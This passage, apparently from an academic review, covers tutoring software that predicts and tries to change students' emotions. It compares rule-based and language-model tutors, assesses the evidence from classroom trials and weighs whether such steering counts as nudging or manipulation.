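The task-sequence messages show the opposite risk. Grawemeyer and colleagues think confused children welcomed a new task because it let them abandon the confusing one, which they call "pedagogically debatable". The network could correctly predict that moving on will make a child feel less confused, but acting on that prediction could mean the child never learns to add fractions.

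The researchers acknowledged assuming that children learn better in a positive state, and they later tested the system in a classroom comparison. Even if the assumption is correct on average, the message that most improves a child's mood may not be the one that teaches her most, so a designer who cares about both mood and learning needs to predict how a message will affect each.

### Putting learning and emotion into one sum

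Cristina Conati of the University of British Columbia had already proposed a way to do this for Prime Climb, a game about factors. Two players climb a mountain of numbered hexagons, and a player falls if she moves to a number that shares a factor with her partner's. If one player is on 9, the other can't safely move to 42, because both numbers are divisible by 3. The game includes a tool that shows the factors of any number. In an informal study, some players ignored the tool even though they kept falling, and many of the weakest players who used it seemed to gain little.

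Conati wanted an animated character to step in when a player wasn't learning, but too much teaching could turn the game into a chore. Her solution, first outlined in *Modeling Students’ Emotions to Improve Learning with Educational Games*, was to use decision theory, in which an agent gives every possible outcome a value called its utility and takes the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(S′ | E, a) × U(S′)

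Here a is an action, E is the evidence so far, S′ is a possible outcome and U(S′) is its utility. The formula has the same form as iTalk2Learn's, but S′ includes what the player knows as well as how she feels. A designer can therefore give more weight to learning to make the character more of a tutor, or to enjoyment to make it more of a playmate. The scoring rule for recommending content involves the same trade-off.

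Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the fractions student would learn 0.05 from the encouragement, 0.3 from the instruction and 0.5 from the hint (these numbers are also invented). If learning and emotion each get half the weight, and confusion scores 0.5, the totals are 0.38 for the encouragement, 0.54 for the instruction and 0.60 for the hint. The hint now has the highest total, although it had the lowest score on emotion alone.

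Conati's design also represents the causes of an emotion. In *Probabilistic Assessment of User's Emotions in Educational Games*, Conati gives the example of a player who is annoyed with the character. If she wants to succeed by herself and resents its help, it should stop giving advice. If she badly wants to avoid falling and is annoyed that it let her fall, it should help more. The model estimates her goals from her personality and the way she plays. The character can also ask her how she feels, and it can save that question for when the evidence conflicts. iTalk2Learn's rule would treat these two players alike if they seemed equally frustrated and had responded to the last advice in the same way.

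#### What was proposed and what was built

Both of these early papers are mainly proposals that sketch the whole decision process but detail only how to estimate emotions. Conati set the probabilities for those estimates herself, using general findings in psychology, and left out any link between emotion and learning for simplicity. She also credits Murray and VanLehn with an earlier tutor that weighed learning against morale, though they didn't explain how it assessed morale.

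Hernández, Sucar and Conati (2009) later presented a working version in *Incorporating an Affective Behavior Model into an Educational Game*. In their version of Prime Climb, Merlin, an animated wizard from Microsoft, gives a written hint and performs an animation such as clapping. The software predicts how each combination of hint and animation would affect the player's knowledge and feelings, calculates a weighted sum of the two benefits, and picks the combination with the highest total. Teachers or schools can set the weights to reflect their priorities.

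The predictions came from 11 maths teachers. They chose 14 suitable animations from the 58 available, then watched a video of one student playing for about five minutes. After each move, they rated the student's feelings and picked a hint and an animation. Hernández and colleagues assumed that the teachers had picked what they believed would help, and set the probabilities to match. For example, when a student made a correct move without seeming to know why it was correct, the teachers often explained the factors. The software therefore raises its estimate of the student's knowledge by a fixed percentage after such an explanation. These probabilities reflect what teachers expected to work, whereas iTalk2Learn's are based on annotators' judgements of how children reacted.

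Hernández and colleagues tried the system with 62 students in four school grades. Within each grade, they randomly assigned students to the full system or to a version with hints but no animations or emotion model. The full system produced significantly larger gains only in the youngest grade, where nine students improved by 1.44 points on average and eight control students by 0.63 (p = 0.04). Even if the system had no effect, testing four grades would give about a 19% chance of at least one result below 0.05. The animations alone could also have caused the difference, since the control group didn't see them.

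To calculate the sum, the designer has to estimate how much each message teaches, which is at least as hard as predicting feelings. The main advantage of the sum is that someone can check the estimates and the weights.

### Language models with an emotion in the prompt

A tutor built on a large language model can work without the table of probabilities. The developer adds a description of the student's emotion or face to the prompt and lets the model decide how to respond. MathBuddy, the 2025 maths tutor by Kar and colleagues, does this with a simple instruction to challenge or motivate the student. Ben Chaabene and colleagues write that MathBuddy's developers reported substantial gains in the teaching quality of its replies. The quality of a reply is not the same as its effect on the student, though better replies may well help.

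Feng, Fleig and colleagues (2026), in *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring*, compared ways of giving a model information about a student's face. In their method, software first measures eight facial movements, such as lowered brows or raised lip corners, in a short video. Fixed thresholds turn the strongest reading of each movement into words, so the tutor might receive "slightly knits eyebrows and moderately widens eyes". This wording has an advantage over a label like "confused" because it describes a movement without specifying what the student feels. The tutor model then has to infer the feeling, and its inference may never appear in the conversation.

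The study had no real students. GPT-5.1 played a student who mostly stayed silent and reacted by choosing a video from a collection in which 320 people imitated set expressions. The tutors were GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and each had 320 conversations of five turns. At every turn, Feng and colleagues gave the same conversation history to four versions of the tutor:

- one with no information about the face
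- one with a random frame from the video
- one with the written description of the face
- one with the frame in which the expression was strongest

For each model, five people ranked the four replies at 100 turns. The table shows which reply they thought responded better to the student's face, on a scale from −1 to 1. A positive score means they preferred the option named first.

| Tutor model | Description over no face | Strongest frame over random frame | Description over strongest frame |
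|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.51 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.02 |

Every model's replies were more responsive to the learner's face when the model had information about it. GPT-5.1 did better with a written description and Claude with the picture, while Gemini showed no reliable difference between the two. The averages seem to leave out ties, so the typical difference across all 100 turns would be smaller. The raters also judged replies based on the description to be somewhat clearer and better teaching than replies written without information about the face. The researchers also used GPT-5.1 as a judge. Its judgments agreed with the raters' on its own replies but slightly favored Gemini's replies written without the description.

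The prompts for the two versions with processed facial information also included instructions for the tutor to think carefully about what the student's expression implied, adjust its next sentence, and never ignore the expression. The other two versions had no such instructions, even though one of them received a picture of the student. Feng and colleagues conclude that picking the strongest frame is necessary, but part of the gap could come from the extra instructions. A fair test would give the same instructions to the tutor with the random frame.

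The raters judged how well a reply responded to a visible expression, but they couldn't judge whether it suited what the student felt, because the student was a language model and the people in the videos were following directions. Feng and colleagues say the next step is to use real students' faces during lessons and test whether more responsive replies improve engagement and learning.

### What disappears with the written policy

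If iTalk2Learn gives a confused child an instruction, someone can look up the reason in the table, which might show a 0.66 chance of improvement for the instruction and 0.60 for encouragement. A teacher could object to ranking flow above confusion, and a researcher could see that the boredom entries are based on almost no data and collect more.

The prompt that Feng and colleagues used instructs the tutor to adjust to the student's expression but doesn't set a target state, list the options or limit how long to leave a confused student alone. How the tutor handles these choices in each reply therefore depends on the model's training. If a school's supplier switches to a newer model, the tutor may start responding differently to frustrated students without anyone having decided that it should.

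Developers can recover part of the policy by experiment. They could give a tutor the same fractions conversation 200 times, half with "smiles" and half with "knits eyebrows", and count how often it explains the mistake, offers encouragement or moves to an easier step. The resulting table would show what the tutor tends to do, but it wouldn't predict how students will feel afterwards, as iTalk2Learn's table is meant to.

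A language model can encourage a child and help her with the problem in the same message, whereas iTalk2Learn has to choose one or the other. The model can also refer to the answer she just typed, such as 2/5. Developers could keep much of that benefit by having a written rule pick the kind of help and a language model write the message. MathBuddy uses a very coarse rule of this type to choose between challenging and motivating the student.

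SLOW, the tutor by Wei, Li and Jiang, still predicts the student's next emotional state. Its method is close to iTalk2Learn's formula, but it makes predictions for whole draft replies rather than kinds of feedback. Developers can record these predictions and compare them with how students say they feel afterwards, which they can't do with a tutor that has only an emotion in its prompt.

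## What trials found when tutors tried to change students' emotions

Predicting how a student will feel after a message is useful only if the message then does her some good, so researchers have to try these systems on students. Three questions apply to each trial:

1. Did the students' emotions change?
2. Did the students learn more?
3. Did they learn more because their emotions changed?

A randomised trial can answer the first two questions. The last is much harder, because a good explanation can improve a student's mood and her score without one causing the other. It helps to give a comparison group the same messages at random moments, which tests whether responding to emotion matters. It also helps to check whether the students whose moods improved were the ones who learned more. Few of these trials did either. Most are also old and used scripted messages, and with fewer than 150 students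 they could easily have missed moderate effects.

### Trials in which some students learned more

The affect-aware version of AutoTutor estimates feelings from the learner's conversation, body movements and face. If she seems mildly bored, the animated tutor might say "This stuff can be kind of dull sometimes" and offer to help her get through it, with a matching facial expression and tone of voice. D'Mello and colleagues describe an experiment that randomly assigned 84 learners to this version or the ordinary one for two 30-minute sessions.

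*A Motivationally Supportive Affect-Sensitive AutoTutor* (D'Mello, Lehman and Graesser, 2011) reports that learners who knew little about the subject learned more from the affect-aware version of AutoTutor in the second session, while learners who knew a lot learned less from it in the first. Those who used it also did better on later tests of applying what they had learned to new problems. The benefit for low-knowledge learners was greatest at deeper levels of comprehension.

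It isn't clear that emotion produced these gains, because the review by D'Mello and colleagues gives no results for boredom, confusion or frustration. The review does report that learners came to see the tutor as more humanlike over the two sessions, especially if they had the affect-aware version, and that this perception strongly predicted how much they learned. The perception may have caused the gains if people try harder for a tutor that seems to notice them, but learners may also see a tutor as more humanlike when it teaches them well.

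GazeTutor, the eye-tracking tutor, targets wandering attention, which often comes before boredom. It tells learners to look back at the screen and repeats what they seem to have missed. In the trial, 48 learners studied four biology topics, some with these gaze-based responses and some without them. The messages redirected learners' gaze, but less so over time. Learners reported no more motivation or engagement with the responses, but they scored higher on questions that required deep reasoning.

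The repetition could explain those scores even if emotion played no part, since hearing an explanation twice helps people learn it. It may also explain why learners with high scholastic aptitude gained substantially, average ones gained a little, and those with low aptitude did somewhat worse. A repeated explanation probably does little for someone who couldn't follow it the first time.

The trial of UNC-ITSPOKE, the spoken physics tutor that gives extra help after correct but unsure answers, had a better comparison. Its developers, Forbes-Riley and Litman, randomly assigned 72 students to get the extra help when they sounded unsure, at random points, or not at all. Including a group that got help at random points separates the benefit of good timing from the benefit of more teaching.

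Students who got well-timed help learned slightly more than the other two groups, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The detector often missed uncertainty, so the tutor had fewer chances to respond than its designers intended. Students who received more of the well-timed help tended to learn more, which Forbes-Riley and Litman take as a sign that the method has promise. That correlation is weak evidence, though, because the tutor responded only to correct answers, which gave students who got more answers right more chances to receive a response.

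### Trials in which students felt better

Wayang Outpost is a geometry tutor with two animated companions, Jane and Jake, who act like fellow students. *Gender Matters* (Arroyo, Woolf and colleagues, 2010) reports a trial of it with 108 students at two Massachusetts high schools. Two-thirds of the students got a companion of randomly chosen gender, and the rest worked without one. All of them used the tutor for three days in place of their usual maths classes.

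The companions had about 50 messages, mostly about effort and the idea that intelligence can grow. They praised students who worked hard even if the answer was wrong. If a student got the right answer without trying, a companion might say "That was too easy for you" and that it hoped the next problem would be harder. The researchers were still checking their model of emotion, so the companions chose messages by estimating the student's effort, mainly from the time spent on each action. The trial is therefore evidence about supportive messages but not about detecting emotions.

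Students with Jane reported less frustration than those without a companion, and students with either companion reported more confidence while using the tutor. Students muted Jake twice as often as Jane, which may be why he had less effect. Everyone improved at maths, but the companions did not affect how much. About every five minutes, the tutor asked students how they felt, and some may have been reluctant to admit frustration to software that had just encouraged them to persist.

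Later studies compared kinds of message, with mixed results. Arroyo, Schultz and colleagues report a randomised study in *Addressing affective states with empathy and growth mindset*. A character that sympathised with students and told them that intelligence can grow helped learning and reduced boredom and anxiety. A character that stressed success and failure ("That is correct") seemed to harm learning and interest and increase anxiety.

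*Addressing student behavior and affect with empathy and growth mindset* (Karumbaiah, Lizarralde and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised study of the maths tutor MathSpring that separated sympathetic messages from growth-mindset messages, which are about intelligence and effort. Students who received more sympathetic messages were more confident, patient and interested. Those who received more growth-mindset messages got more problems right at the first attempt but valued maths less and scored lower on the final test. These are correlations with the number of messages, which may have depended partly on how each student was doing. A student who keeps making mistakes will probably get more messages about failure. Still, the two studies give designers little reason to assume that messages about effort will help.

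#### The classroom test of iTalk2Learn

The team behind the fractions tutor iTalk2Learn compared its full system with a version that chose feedback by performance alone. Forty-one children used the full system for 40 minutes and 36 used the other. *Affecting Off-Task Behaviour* (Grawemeyer, Mavrikis and colleagues, 2016) reported that children with the full system were less bored and less often off task, though only the difference in off-task behaviour was statistically significant. In a fuller analysis a year later, the team counted both differences as significant. Among the 47 children whom observers watched, boredom and off-task behaviour were each about half as common with the full system.

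The effect on learning is uncertain. On a six-question fractions test, the average score rose from 2.49 to 3.83 with the full system and from 2.44 to 3.33 with the other version. The full system's extra gain of about half a question could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). The difference looked largest among children who started with low scores, but the team judged the sample too small to test this formally.

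The two versions also differed in ways that make the drop in boredom hard to interpret. Only the full system sent encouraging messages and prompted children to talk aloud. The other version gave most of its feedback through the glowing light bulb, which lit up about 40 times per child, against nine or ten in the full system. Children could tire of a bulb that lights up roughly once a minute, however well the software reads emotions. The observers could probably also tell which version each child had, since one group was talking.

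The researchers also found that neither boredom nor any other observed state predicted the children's final test scores after accounting for what each child knew beforehand. They observed only 47 children, so there could still be a link, but the result doesn't support the idea that the children learned more because they were less bored.

### Interventions that changed little

Padrón-Rivera and colleagues built a tutor that offered a hint whenever it detected confusion or frustration, hoping to get the student concentrating again before she got bored. It also congratulated her on correct answers. Zambrano and colleagues report that the tutor had no effect on students' emotions. They suggest that systems like this may step in too late, when a feeling is already hard to change, which is one reason they tried to predict feelings. The hints may also have been unhelpful or gone to the wrong students.

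An agent for the algebra tutor Aplusix estimated students' emotions from how long they took and how many steps they used, then sent motivational messages. The 80 learners in a trial preferred the version with the agent to the ordinary one but didn't learn more from it, so a satisfaction survey alone would have overstated its benefit.

#### A companion that copied the learner

In *Evidence for Gender Specific Approaches to the Development of Emotionally Intelligent Learning*, Burleson and Picard gave 11- to 13-year-olds a hard seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes at least 127 moves, and an animated companion called Casey. For half the children, sensors measured facial expression, posture, skin response and grip on the mouse, and Casey copied these four seconds later, swaying when they squeezed the mouse and reddening when their skin response rose. For the others, Casey replayed movements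 recorded from earlier children.

After four minutes Casey stepped in with one of two kinds of support. Some children got sympathetic questions about how they felt and a reminder that the mind is like a muscle that grows with exercise. Others got advice about the puzzle, such as thinking about which small disks were in the way. Casey then left, and the children could carry on or quit. The researchers recruited 76 children and analysed 61. They left out ten because of events such as power cuts and school meetings, and five who already knew the puzzle or who solved it.

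Neither the copying nor the emotional support had the predicted effects on frustration, persistence or motivation. The trial did not measure learning. One weakness was that every child first saw a ten-minute slide show about the mind being like a muscle, so the children who got puzzle advice had already heard the main emotional message.

The researchers then looked at girls and boys separately and found some opposite patterns. Boys liked Casey better when he gave puzzle advice and reported about twice as much frustration after emotional support. Girls responded more warmly to emotional support. They reported less frustration with it than with puzzle advice if Casey copied them, and more if he didn't. Burleson and Picard describe these comparisons as unplanned and give them less weight. Each version of the experiment had only five to nine girls and five to nine boys.

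#### Pep talks for cadets

DeFalco, Georgoulas-Sherry and colleagues, in *Motivational feedback messages as interventions to frustration in GIFT*, tested messages on cadets at the US military academy at West Point who were learning to treat bleeding in a combat-medicine game. The game had five scenarios, two of them impossible to win. When a log-based detector decided that a cadet was frustrated, the software played a short recording, at most once per scenario. Each cadet belonged to one of five groups:

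- One group heard why the skill matters, for instance that tourniquets could have prevented 17–19% of deaths in Vietnam.
- Another heard appeals to army identity, mostly quotations from generals such as Patton.
- A third heard messages meant to build self-efficacy, the belief that you can succeed, such as "Difficult doesn't mean impossible."
- Two comparison groups heard either neutral facts about the history of battlefield medicine or nothing.

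With complete data from 124 cadets, the researchers found no significant difference between groups in how often the detector registered frustration (p = 0.68) or in how much the cadets learned (p = 0.82). The self-efficacy group did better only after the researchers adjusted for frustration and its interactions with the messages and test scores. That adjustment is hard to interpret because the detector counted frustration during the same scenarios in which the software played the messages, and the messages could have changed how frustrated the cadets were.

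The detector also affected when a message came but not who got it, because every cadet in a message group heard one in each of the last four scenarios. Zambrano and colleagues report that self-efficacy messages did not help in a later study with a less frustrating learning environment. They suggest that the messages' effect may depend on the setting, which is possible, since encouragement is less useful when students aren't struggling. Given how the first result arose, the messages may also have had no effect in the first study.

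#### Scooter the Tutor

Scooter is a cartoon dog that discourages students from gaming a tutoring system by guessing rapidly or clicking through hints. He looks happy while a student works properly, but sad and then angry if she games. If she gets an answer that way, he gives her extra exercises on what she skipped. In an American trial, Scooter reduced gaming and improved learning among the students who gamed. Students who received many of his interventions liked him less.

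*The Effects of an Interactive Software Agent on Student Affective Dynamics*, by Rodrigo, Baker and colleagues, examined whether emotion explained the benefit. The researchers gave 126 students at a high school in the Philippines a tutor on drawing scatterplots, which included Scooter for 64 students but not for the other 62. Observers recorded the students' emotions over 80 minutes.

| State | Without Scooter | With Scooter |
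|---|---|---|
| Confusion | 47.2% | 52.3% |
| Engaged concentration | 43.5% | 37.2% |
| Boredom | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| Frustration | 0.4% | 0.3% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The evidence that Scooter improves learning came from different students in another country, so the two results don't show that it improves learning without changing emotions. In the Philippines, it didn't improve learning either. Average scores rose from 17% to 61% across both groups, and the results slightly favored the students who worked without Scooter.

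Students with Scooter also gamed the system more, about 19% of the time compared with 12%. Many told the researchers that they did it on purpose to get his exercises, which the designers had meant partly as a penalty for cheating but the students saw as extra help. They also liked him, and rated him 5.55 out of 6 on average for genuinely caring about their learning.

Rodrigo and colleagues had seen a similar gap between learning and emotion with Paul, a companion in an ecology tutor. Paul looked worried and urged students on when their motivation seemed low. In earlier research, students had learned more with Paul. When the researchers observed students' emotions, they found that Paul helped students stay delighted for longer but did not help them stay concentrated, which was more useful. They suspect that something other than better moods produced the learning gains.

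### Getting learners to see the task differently

Other researchers have asked learners to change what a task means to them, which psychologists call reappraisal. D'Mello and colleagues describe two experiments on it by Strain and D'Mello. In the first, 93 people spent 45 minutes reading the US Constitution and Bill of Rights and answering questions. One group imagined applying for a job as a copy-editor at a powerful law firm and checked the text for mistakes to show their skill. A second group checked for mistakes without imagining the job, and a third only read and answered the questions.

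People who imagined the job felt more positive and engaged than those who only read, reported less confusion and frustration, and learned more. They also learned more than people who only checked for mistakes, so checking can't explain the whole benefit. In a second experiment with 138 people, the researchers compared the same instruction with several alternatives, including an ordinary control condition and an instruction to hide all signs of emotion. Imagining the job, a form of reappraisal, again improved mood, engagement and learning.

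These are the best results among the trials here, because both emotions and learning improved and one comparison group did nearly the same task. But they leave the third question open. Imagining a job application could have made people read more carefully regardless of how they felt, and careful reading could then have reduced their confusion. Engagement doesn't seem to explain the results, since the people who imagined the job learned more than those who only checked for mistakes but were no more engaged.

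The experiments also tested an instruction given at the start, and no software estimated anyone's emotions. Strain and D'Mello hoped tutors could suggest reappraisal at suitable moments. A tutor might ask the fractions student to imagine adjusting a recipe for a restaurant, but a 13-year-old who has stopped typing may be less willing to do this than an adult in an experiment.

Two trials with ASSISTments tested videos in which teachers explained why a difficult maths exercise was worth doing. The videos slightly improved students' moods in one trial (24 students) and got more students to finish their homework in the other (60 students). D'Mello and colleagues say the trials need to be repeated with larger samples.

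#### False heartbeats

People judge their feelings partly from their bodies, so false information about the body might change those feelings. During a difficult task, Strain, Azevedo and D'Mello (2013) played some learners a fast heartbeat and others a resting one, and led both groups to believe the heartbeat was their own.

Learners who heard a heartbeat reported feeling more positive and energetic than those who heard nothing. They were also more confident in their judgements about their learning, and they did better on questions that required inferences, but not on other questions. The speed of the heartbeat made no difference. If the method worked by convincing people they were excited, the fast heartbeat should have had a larger effect. Perhaps any heartbeat makes people pay attention to themselves, or perhaps a steady sound helps them concentrate. A comparison with a ticking clock would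 help separate these explanations.

### Tutors built on language models

A language model can easily produce sympathy in every reply, so it matters more whether that sympathy affects students. Tests of MathBuddy and of tutors given descriptions of students' faces mostly measured the quality of the tutor's replies, while Sharmin and colleagues examined what students wrote after receiving them.

Their 2026 study used conversations between undergraduates on an artificial intelligence course and a tutor built on GPT-4o mini, a small model now well out of date. They picked out 1,718 moments, from 152 students, when a student was still confused after an earlier reply. For each, they recorded whether the tutor's next reply acknowledged the difficulty or offered encouragement, whether it gave a concrete example or comparison, and how long it was. They then checked whether the student's next message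 showed understanding or more confusion.

| The tutor's reply | Next message showed understanding | Next message showed confusion |
|---|---|---|
| With encouragement or sympathy | 10.1% | 31.3% |
| Without it | 11.9% | 25.1% |
| With a concrete example or comparison | 21.1% | 15.6% |
| Without one | 11.2% | 26.4% |

After the researchers controlled for the other features, they found no detectable link between encouragement or sympathy and either outcome. Students had about twice the odds of understanding when replies included examples, and about 20% lower odds for each extra 100 words. The average reply was 442 words long.

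Encouragement or sympathy may still have affected understanding, even though no link was detected. Only 198 of the replies contained either, and the results are compatible with anything from 37% lower odds of understanding to 67% higher. The tutor also didn't choose its replies at random. It may have offered more sympathy and longer explanations to students who were struggling more, which would make both look less useful than they are.

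The outcome measure is also rough. Sharmin and colleagues counted a student as understanding if she said so or if she moved to a new topic without showing more confusion, which a student who had given up might also do. They didn't measure how students felt or what they learned. Sympathy could still keep a student working for another half-hour, but one message is too short a period to show that.

Other studies that Sharmin and colleagues review had similar results. In one, feedback with praise, encouragement and emojis made students less angry and demotivated than neutral feedback did, but it didn't necessarily increase their engagement or improve their work. In another, praise and encouragement helped people retain material at a shallow level, but didn't help them apply it to new problems any more than neutral feedback did. So there is some evidence that warm feedback from an AI improves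 how people feel, but much less that it improves their understanding. A cautious designer could have the tutor put one sympathetic sentence before a short worked example, since the sentence takes little time to read and the example seems more likely to help.

### Which students benefit

D'Mello and colleagues conclude that the effects of these interventions almost always depended on who the students were or what they were doing. If so, an average result can hide benefits for some students and harm to others. But researchers who compare enough subgroups will find some differences by chance.

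Results that recur across trials deserve more attention. Learners who started with little knowledge did better with the affect-aware AutoTutor, and there was a hint of the same pattern in iTalk2Learn. This makes sense because students who know less get stuck more often, which gives a supportive tutor more to respond to. GazeTutor helped the most able learners instead, but it repeated explanations rather than offering comfort. Designers can use these results fairly easily, since tutoring systems already estimate what each student knows. AutoTutor might, for example, give sympathetic messages only to learners who are getting a lot wrong.

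There is weaker evidence for Arroyo and colleagues' view that Wayang Outpost's companions are especially helpful to girls. Girls with a companion reported more confidence than girls without one, and girls with Jane reported less frustration. But when the researchers tested whether the companions helped girls more than boys, they found significant differences for excitement and for students' opinions of the tutor, but not for confidence or frustration.

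Gender may also be a proxy for confidence. Before using Wayang Outpost, girls did about as well as boys on the maths test (47% and 50%) but rated their confidence at 3.1 on a six-point scale, compared with 3.8 for boys. High-achieving girls were about as confident as low-achieving boys. A tutor that reassured all girls and no boys would reassure many girls who didn't need it and miss the unconfident boys. Asking each student one question about confidence would probably be a better guide.

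### Answers to the three questions

The table lists the answers to the three questions for each trial. "Unknown" means that the published results described here aren't enough to answer the question, and a dash means that the question doesn't apply because there was no measured improvement in learning.

| Trial | Did emotions change? | Did learning improve? | Was emotion the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
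| Affective AutoTutor (84 learners) | Unknown | Yes for low-knowledge learners in session two; worse for high-knowledge learners in session one | Unknown |
| GazeTutor (48) | No change in reported engagement | Yes, on deep-reasoning questions | Probably not; repetition is a simpler explanation |
| UNC-ITSPOKE (72) | Unknown | Not significantly | – |
| Wayang Outpost (108) | Yes: less frustration with Jane, more confidence with either companion | No more than without companions | – |
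| Sympathetic, growth-mindset character (Arroyo, Schultz and colleagues) | Yes: less boredom and anxiety | Yes | Unknown |
| MathSpring messages, 2017 | Sympathy went with confidence and interest | Growth-mindset messages went with lower final scores | – |
| iTalk2Learn (77) | Yes: less boredom, though the versions differed in other ways | Not significantly | No sign of it |
| Padrón-Rivera's hints | No | Unknown | Unknown |
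| Aplusix agent (80) | Unknown | No | – |
| Casey (61 analysed) | Not overall; opposite patterns in girls and boys | Not measured | – |
| Messages for cadets (124) | No | Not in the simple comparison | Not by reducing frustration |
| Scooter, United States | Unknown | Yes, among students who gamed the system | Unknown |
| Scooter, Philippines (126) | Hardly | No | – |
| Imagining a job application (93 and 138) | Yes | Yes | Possibly, but more careful reading could explain it |
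| False heartbeats | Yes | Yes, on inference questions | Possibly, but the speed of the heartbeat made no difference |
| Sympathy from a language-model tutor (152 students) | Not measured, apart from confusion, which showed no detectable link | Not measured; no detectable link with understanding in the next message | – |

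## When steering a student's emotion is manipulation

Many people would consider some of the interventions in these trials underhand. Researchers played learners a heartbeat that wasn't their own, and scripted arguments between animated characters to confuse the listener. But hardly anyone would object to a clear explanation when a student is stuck. People who argue about such software tend to use the words "nudge" and "manipulation", but neither fits all of these interventions.

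### Whether these interventions are nudges

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the word "nudge" in their 2008 book of that name. A nudge predictably changes what people do by changing how their options appear, "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". In one of their examples, a cafeteria manager puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake, but customers can still take the cake.

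A ranked list of resources can be a nudge in this sense. If a recommender puts a fraction-bar video at the top because the fractions student seems frustrated, she can scroll down and pick something else. If the program opens the video by itself and won't let her leave it, she has no other option. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, distinguishes software that guides a person's decision from software that makes the decision for them, and classes the second kind as coercive design. A tutor that simply assigns the next problem is software of the second kind.

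Messages are harder to classify. iTalk2Learn's glowing light bulb is a nudge towards reading some advice, since a child can leave it alone. She can also ignore the advice in a pop-up, but the pop-up still interrupts her. Thaler and Sunstein were also writing about behaviour, such as taking fruit or cake, so a message that calms a student doesn't nudge her until her calmness affects something she does, such as trying another sum.

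An intervention isn't more acceptable just because it falls outside the definition of manipulation. The usual defence of nudges is that people can ignore them, and a designer can't use that defence for a task the student can't decline. Schools may have other grounds for making work compulsory.

#### Hypernudges

Yeung uses "hypernudge" for a nudge that software keeps adjusting to the individual. In her comparison, a speed hump gives every driver the same jolt, including ambulance drivers, while Google Maps tracks the car and the traffic and suggests a new route if the driver turns off. Drivers can disobey both, but Yeung thinks personal, constantly updated guidance is less obtrusive and much more powerful.

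A hypernudge, as Yeung describes it, uses data in three ways. The software adjusts a person's options as they react, sends data back to the designer (who may find other uses for it), and adjusts the options again based on trends across all its users. Some tutors do more of this than others. MathBuddy's rule for choosing between challenge and motivation stays the same, whereas iTalk2Learn revises its probabilities for each child. A recommender that learns from the reactions of thousands of students comes closest to Yeung's description, if students can decline its suggestions.

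Yeung was writing mainly about companies such as Google and Facebook, and her claim that hypernudges are extremely powerful doesn't fit the tutors tested so far, several of which hardly changed students' feelings. This is reassuring for now, but it doesn't settle whether the attempt to change them was acceptable, and designers are trying to make their tutors more effective.

#### Machine behaviourism

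Behaviourism, a school of psychology, explains what people do by their surroundings, rewards and penalties rather than their thoughts. Knox, Williamson and Bayne argue that educational software is reviving it. They call the combination of behaviourist theory and machine learning "machine behaviourism", and say it shapes learners' behaviour towards aims fixed in advance, apparently at the expense of students' autonomy and participation.

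Richter (2025), in *The ethical acceptability of personalization via intelligent systems in education*, makes a similar complaint about "smart classrooms", which use sensors to monitor students. He thinks the designers treat concentration as good behaviour and arrange the room to produce it. He points out that in the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's theory, control is hidden and people merely feel free, so a learner needn't know that anyone is regulating her.

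The charge fits Scooter, the cartoon dog with the penalty exercises, well. But students in the Philippines went looking for those exercises, so even a behaviourist design has to account for how students interpret it. The charge fits AutoTutor less well because AutoTutor teaches by conversation. Schools have also always had aims fixed in advance, in the form of a curriculum. The complaint about participation is harder to answer. A student can usually find out that she is supposed to learn fractions, but she may not know that she is supposed to feel engaged, or that the software responds when she doesn't.

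### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers haven't agreed on what manipulation is. Two books about it came out in 2025, and the Journal of Practical Ethics planned an issue for September 2026 in which their authors would debate each other. Three accounts are especially useful here because they differ on what makes influence manipulative: what the influencer hides, how little the other person gets to think, or the direction in which the influencer pushes them.

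#### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as imposing a hidden influence on someone's decision-making. It contrasts this with persuasion, which openly offers reasons or incentives, and coercion, which removes every acceptable option but one. A manipulated person doesn't fully know why she acted, unlike someone who hands over her wallet at gunpoint.

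One account of manipulation uses the example of a person who loves martinis but agrees that she shouldn't drink. Friends who wave martinis in front of her are tempting her, but she can see what they're doing and decide for herself. If other friends secretly agree to post articles about alcohol and weight gain where she'll see them, and she stays sober as a result, then on this account they have manipulated her, even though she does what she herself thinks best. A tutor's good intentions therefore wouldn't rule out manipulation.

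An influence can count as open even if people don't understand the psychology behind it. Anyone who sees a frightening picture on a cigarette packet can guess that health officials want to put smokers off. If the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the pictures to turn smokers into drinkers, the influence would be hidden, because it relied on people's reasonable assumptions being wrong. Susser and colleagues also worry more about influence that exploits a weakness and targets an individual. An affect detector could make both easier, since it estimates when a particular student is frustrated or bored.

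The main difficulty is that some manipulation seems obvious to its victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as examples. Susser and colleagues reply that a person who knows she is being guilt-tripped has either given in to a bad reason or had no real choice, and that neither is manipulation. This preserves their definition but goes against how people normally use the word.

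#### Too little room for reflection

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) calls an attempt to influence people's choices manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage or appeal to their capacity for reflection and deliberation. Manipulation therefore comes in degrees, and many attempts at influence fall somewhere between subliminal advertising, which is clearly manipulative, and a road sign warning of deer, which clearly isn't.

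The definition includes the word "sufficiently" because without it, a friend who recommends a restaurant in a cheerful voice would count as a manipulator. Susser and colleagues object that the word requires a value judgement about how much reflection is enough. They are right, and the judgement is particularly awkward in a classroom, where a tutor that explained every choice would have little time left to teach.

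Sunstein's definition of manipulation covers attempts to influence choices. In a footnote, he says that taking someone to lunch to cheer her up isn't manipulation, even though lunch doesn't appeal to her reason, as long as nobody is trying to affect what she decides. A tutor that relieves distress for its own sake could fall under this exception, but one that cheers a student up so that she'll do ten more problems probably couldn't.

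In a commentary on Sunstein's account, the philosopher Anne Barnhill (2016) says she thinks it leaves something out. Some responses, such as an immediate attraction to a food or a person, are properly automatic. Sunstein concedes that playing on them might be manipulation even though nobody was supposed to be deliberating. Emotions during a lesson are often automatic too, since a student doesn't become bored by weighing evidence.

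#### A push away from the proper standard

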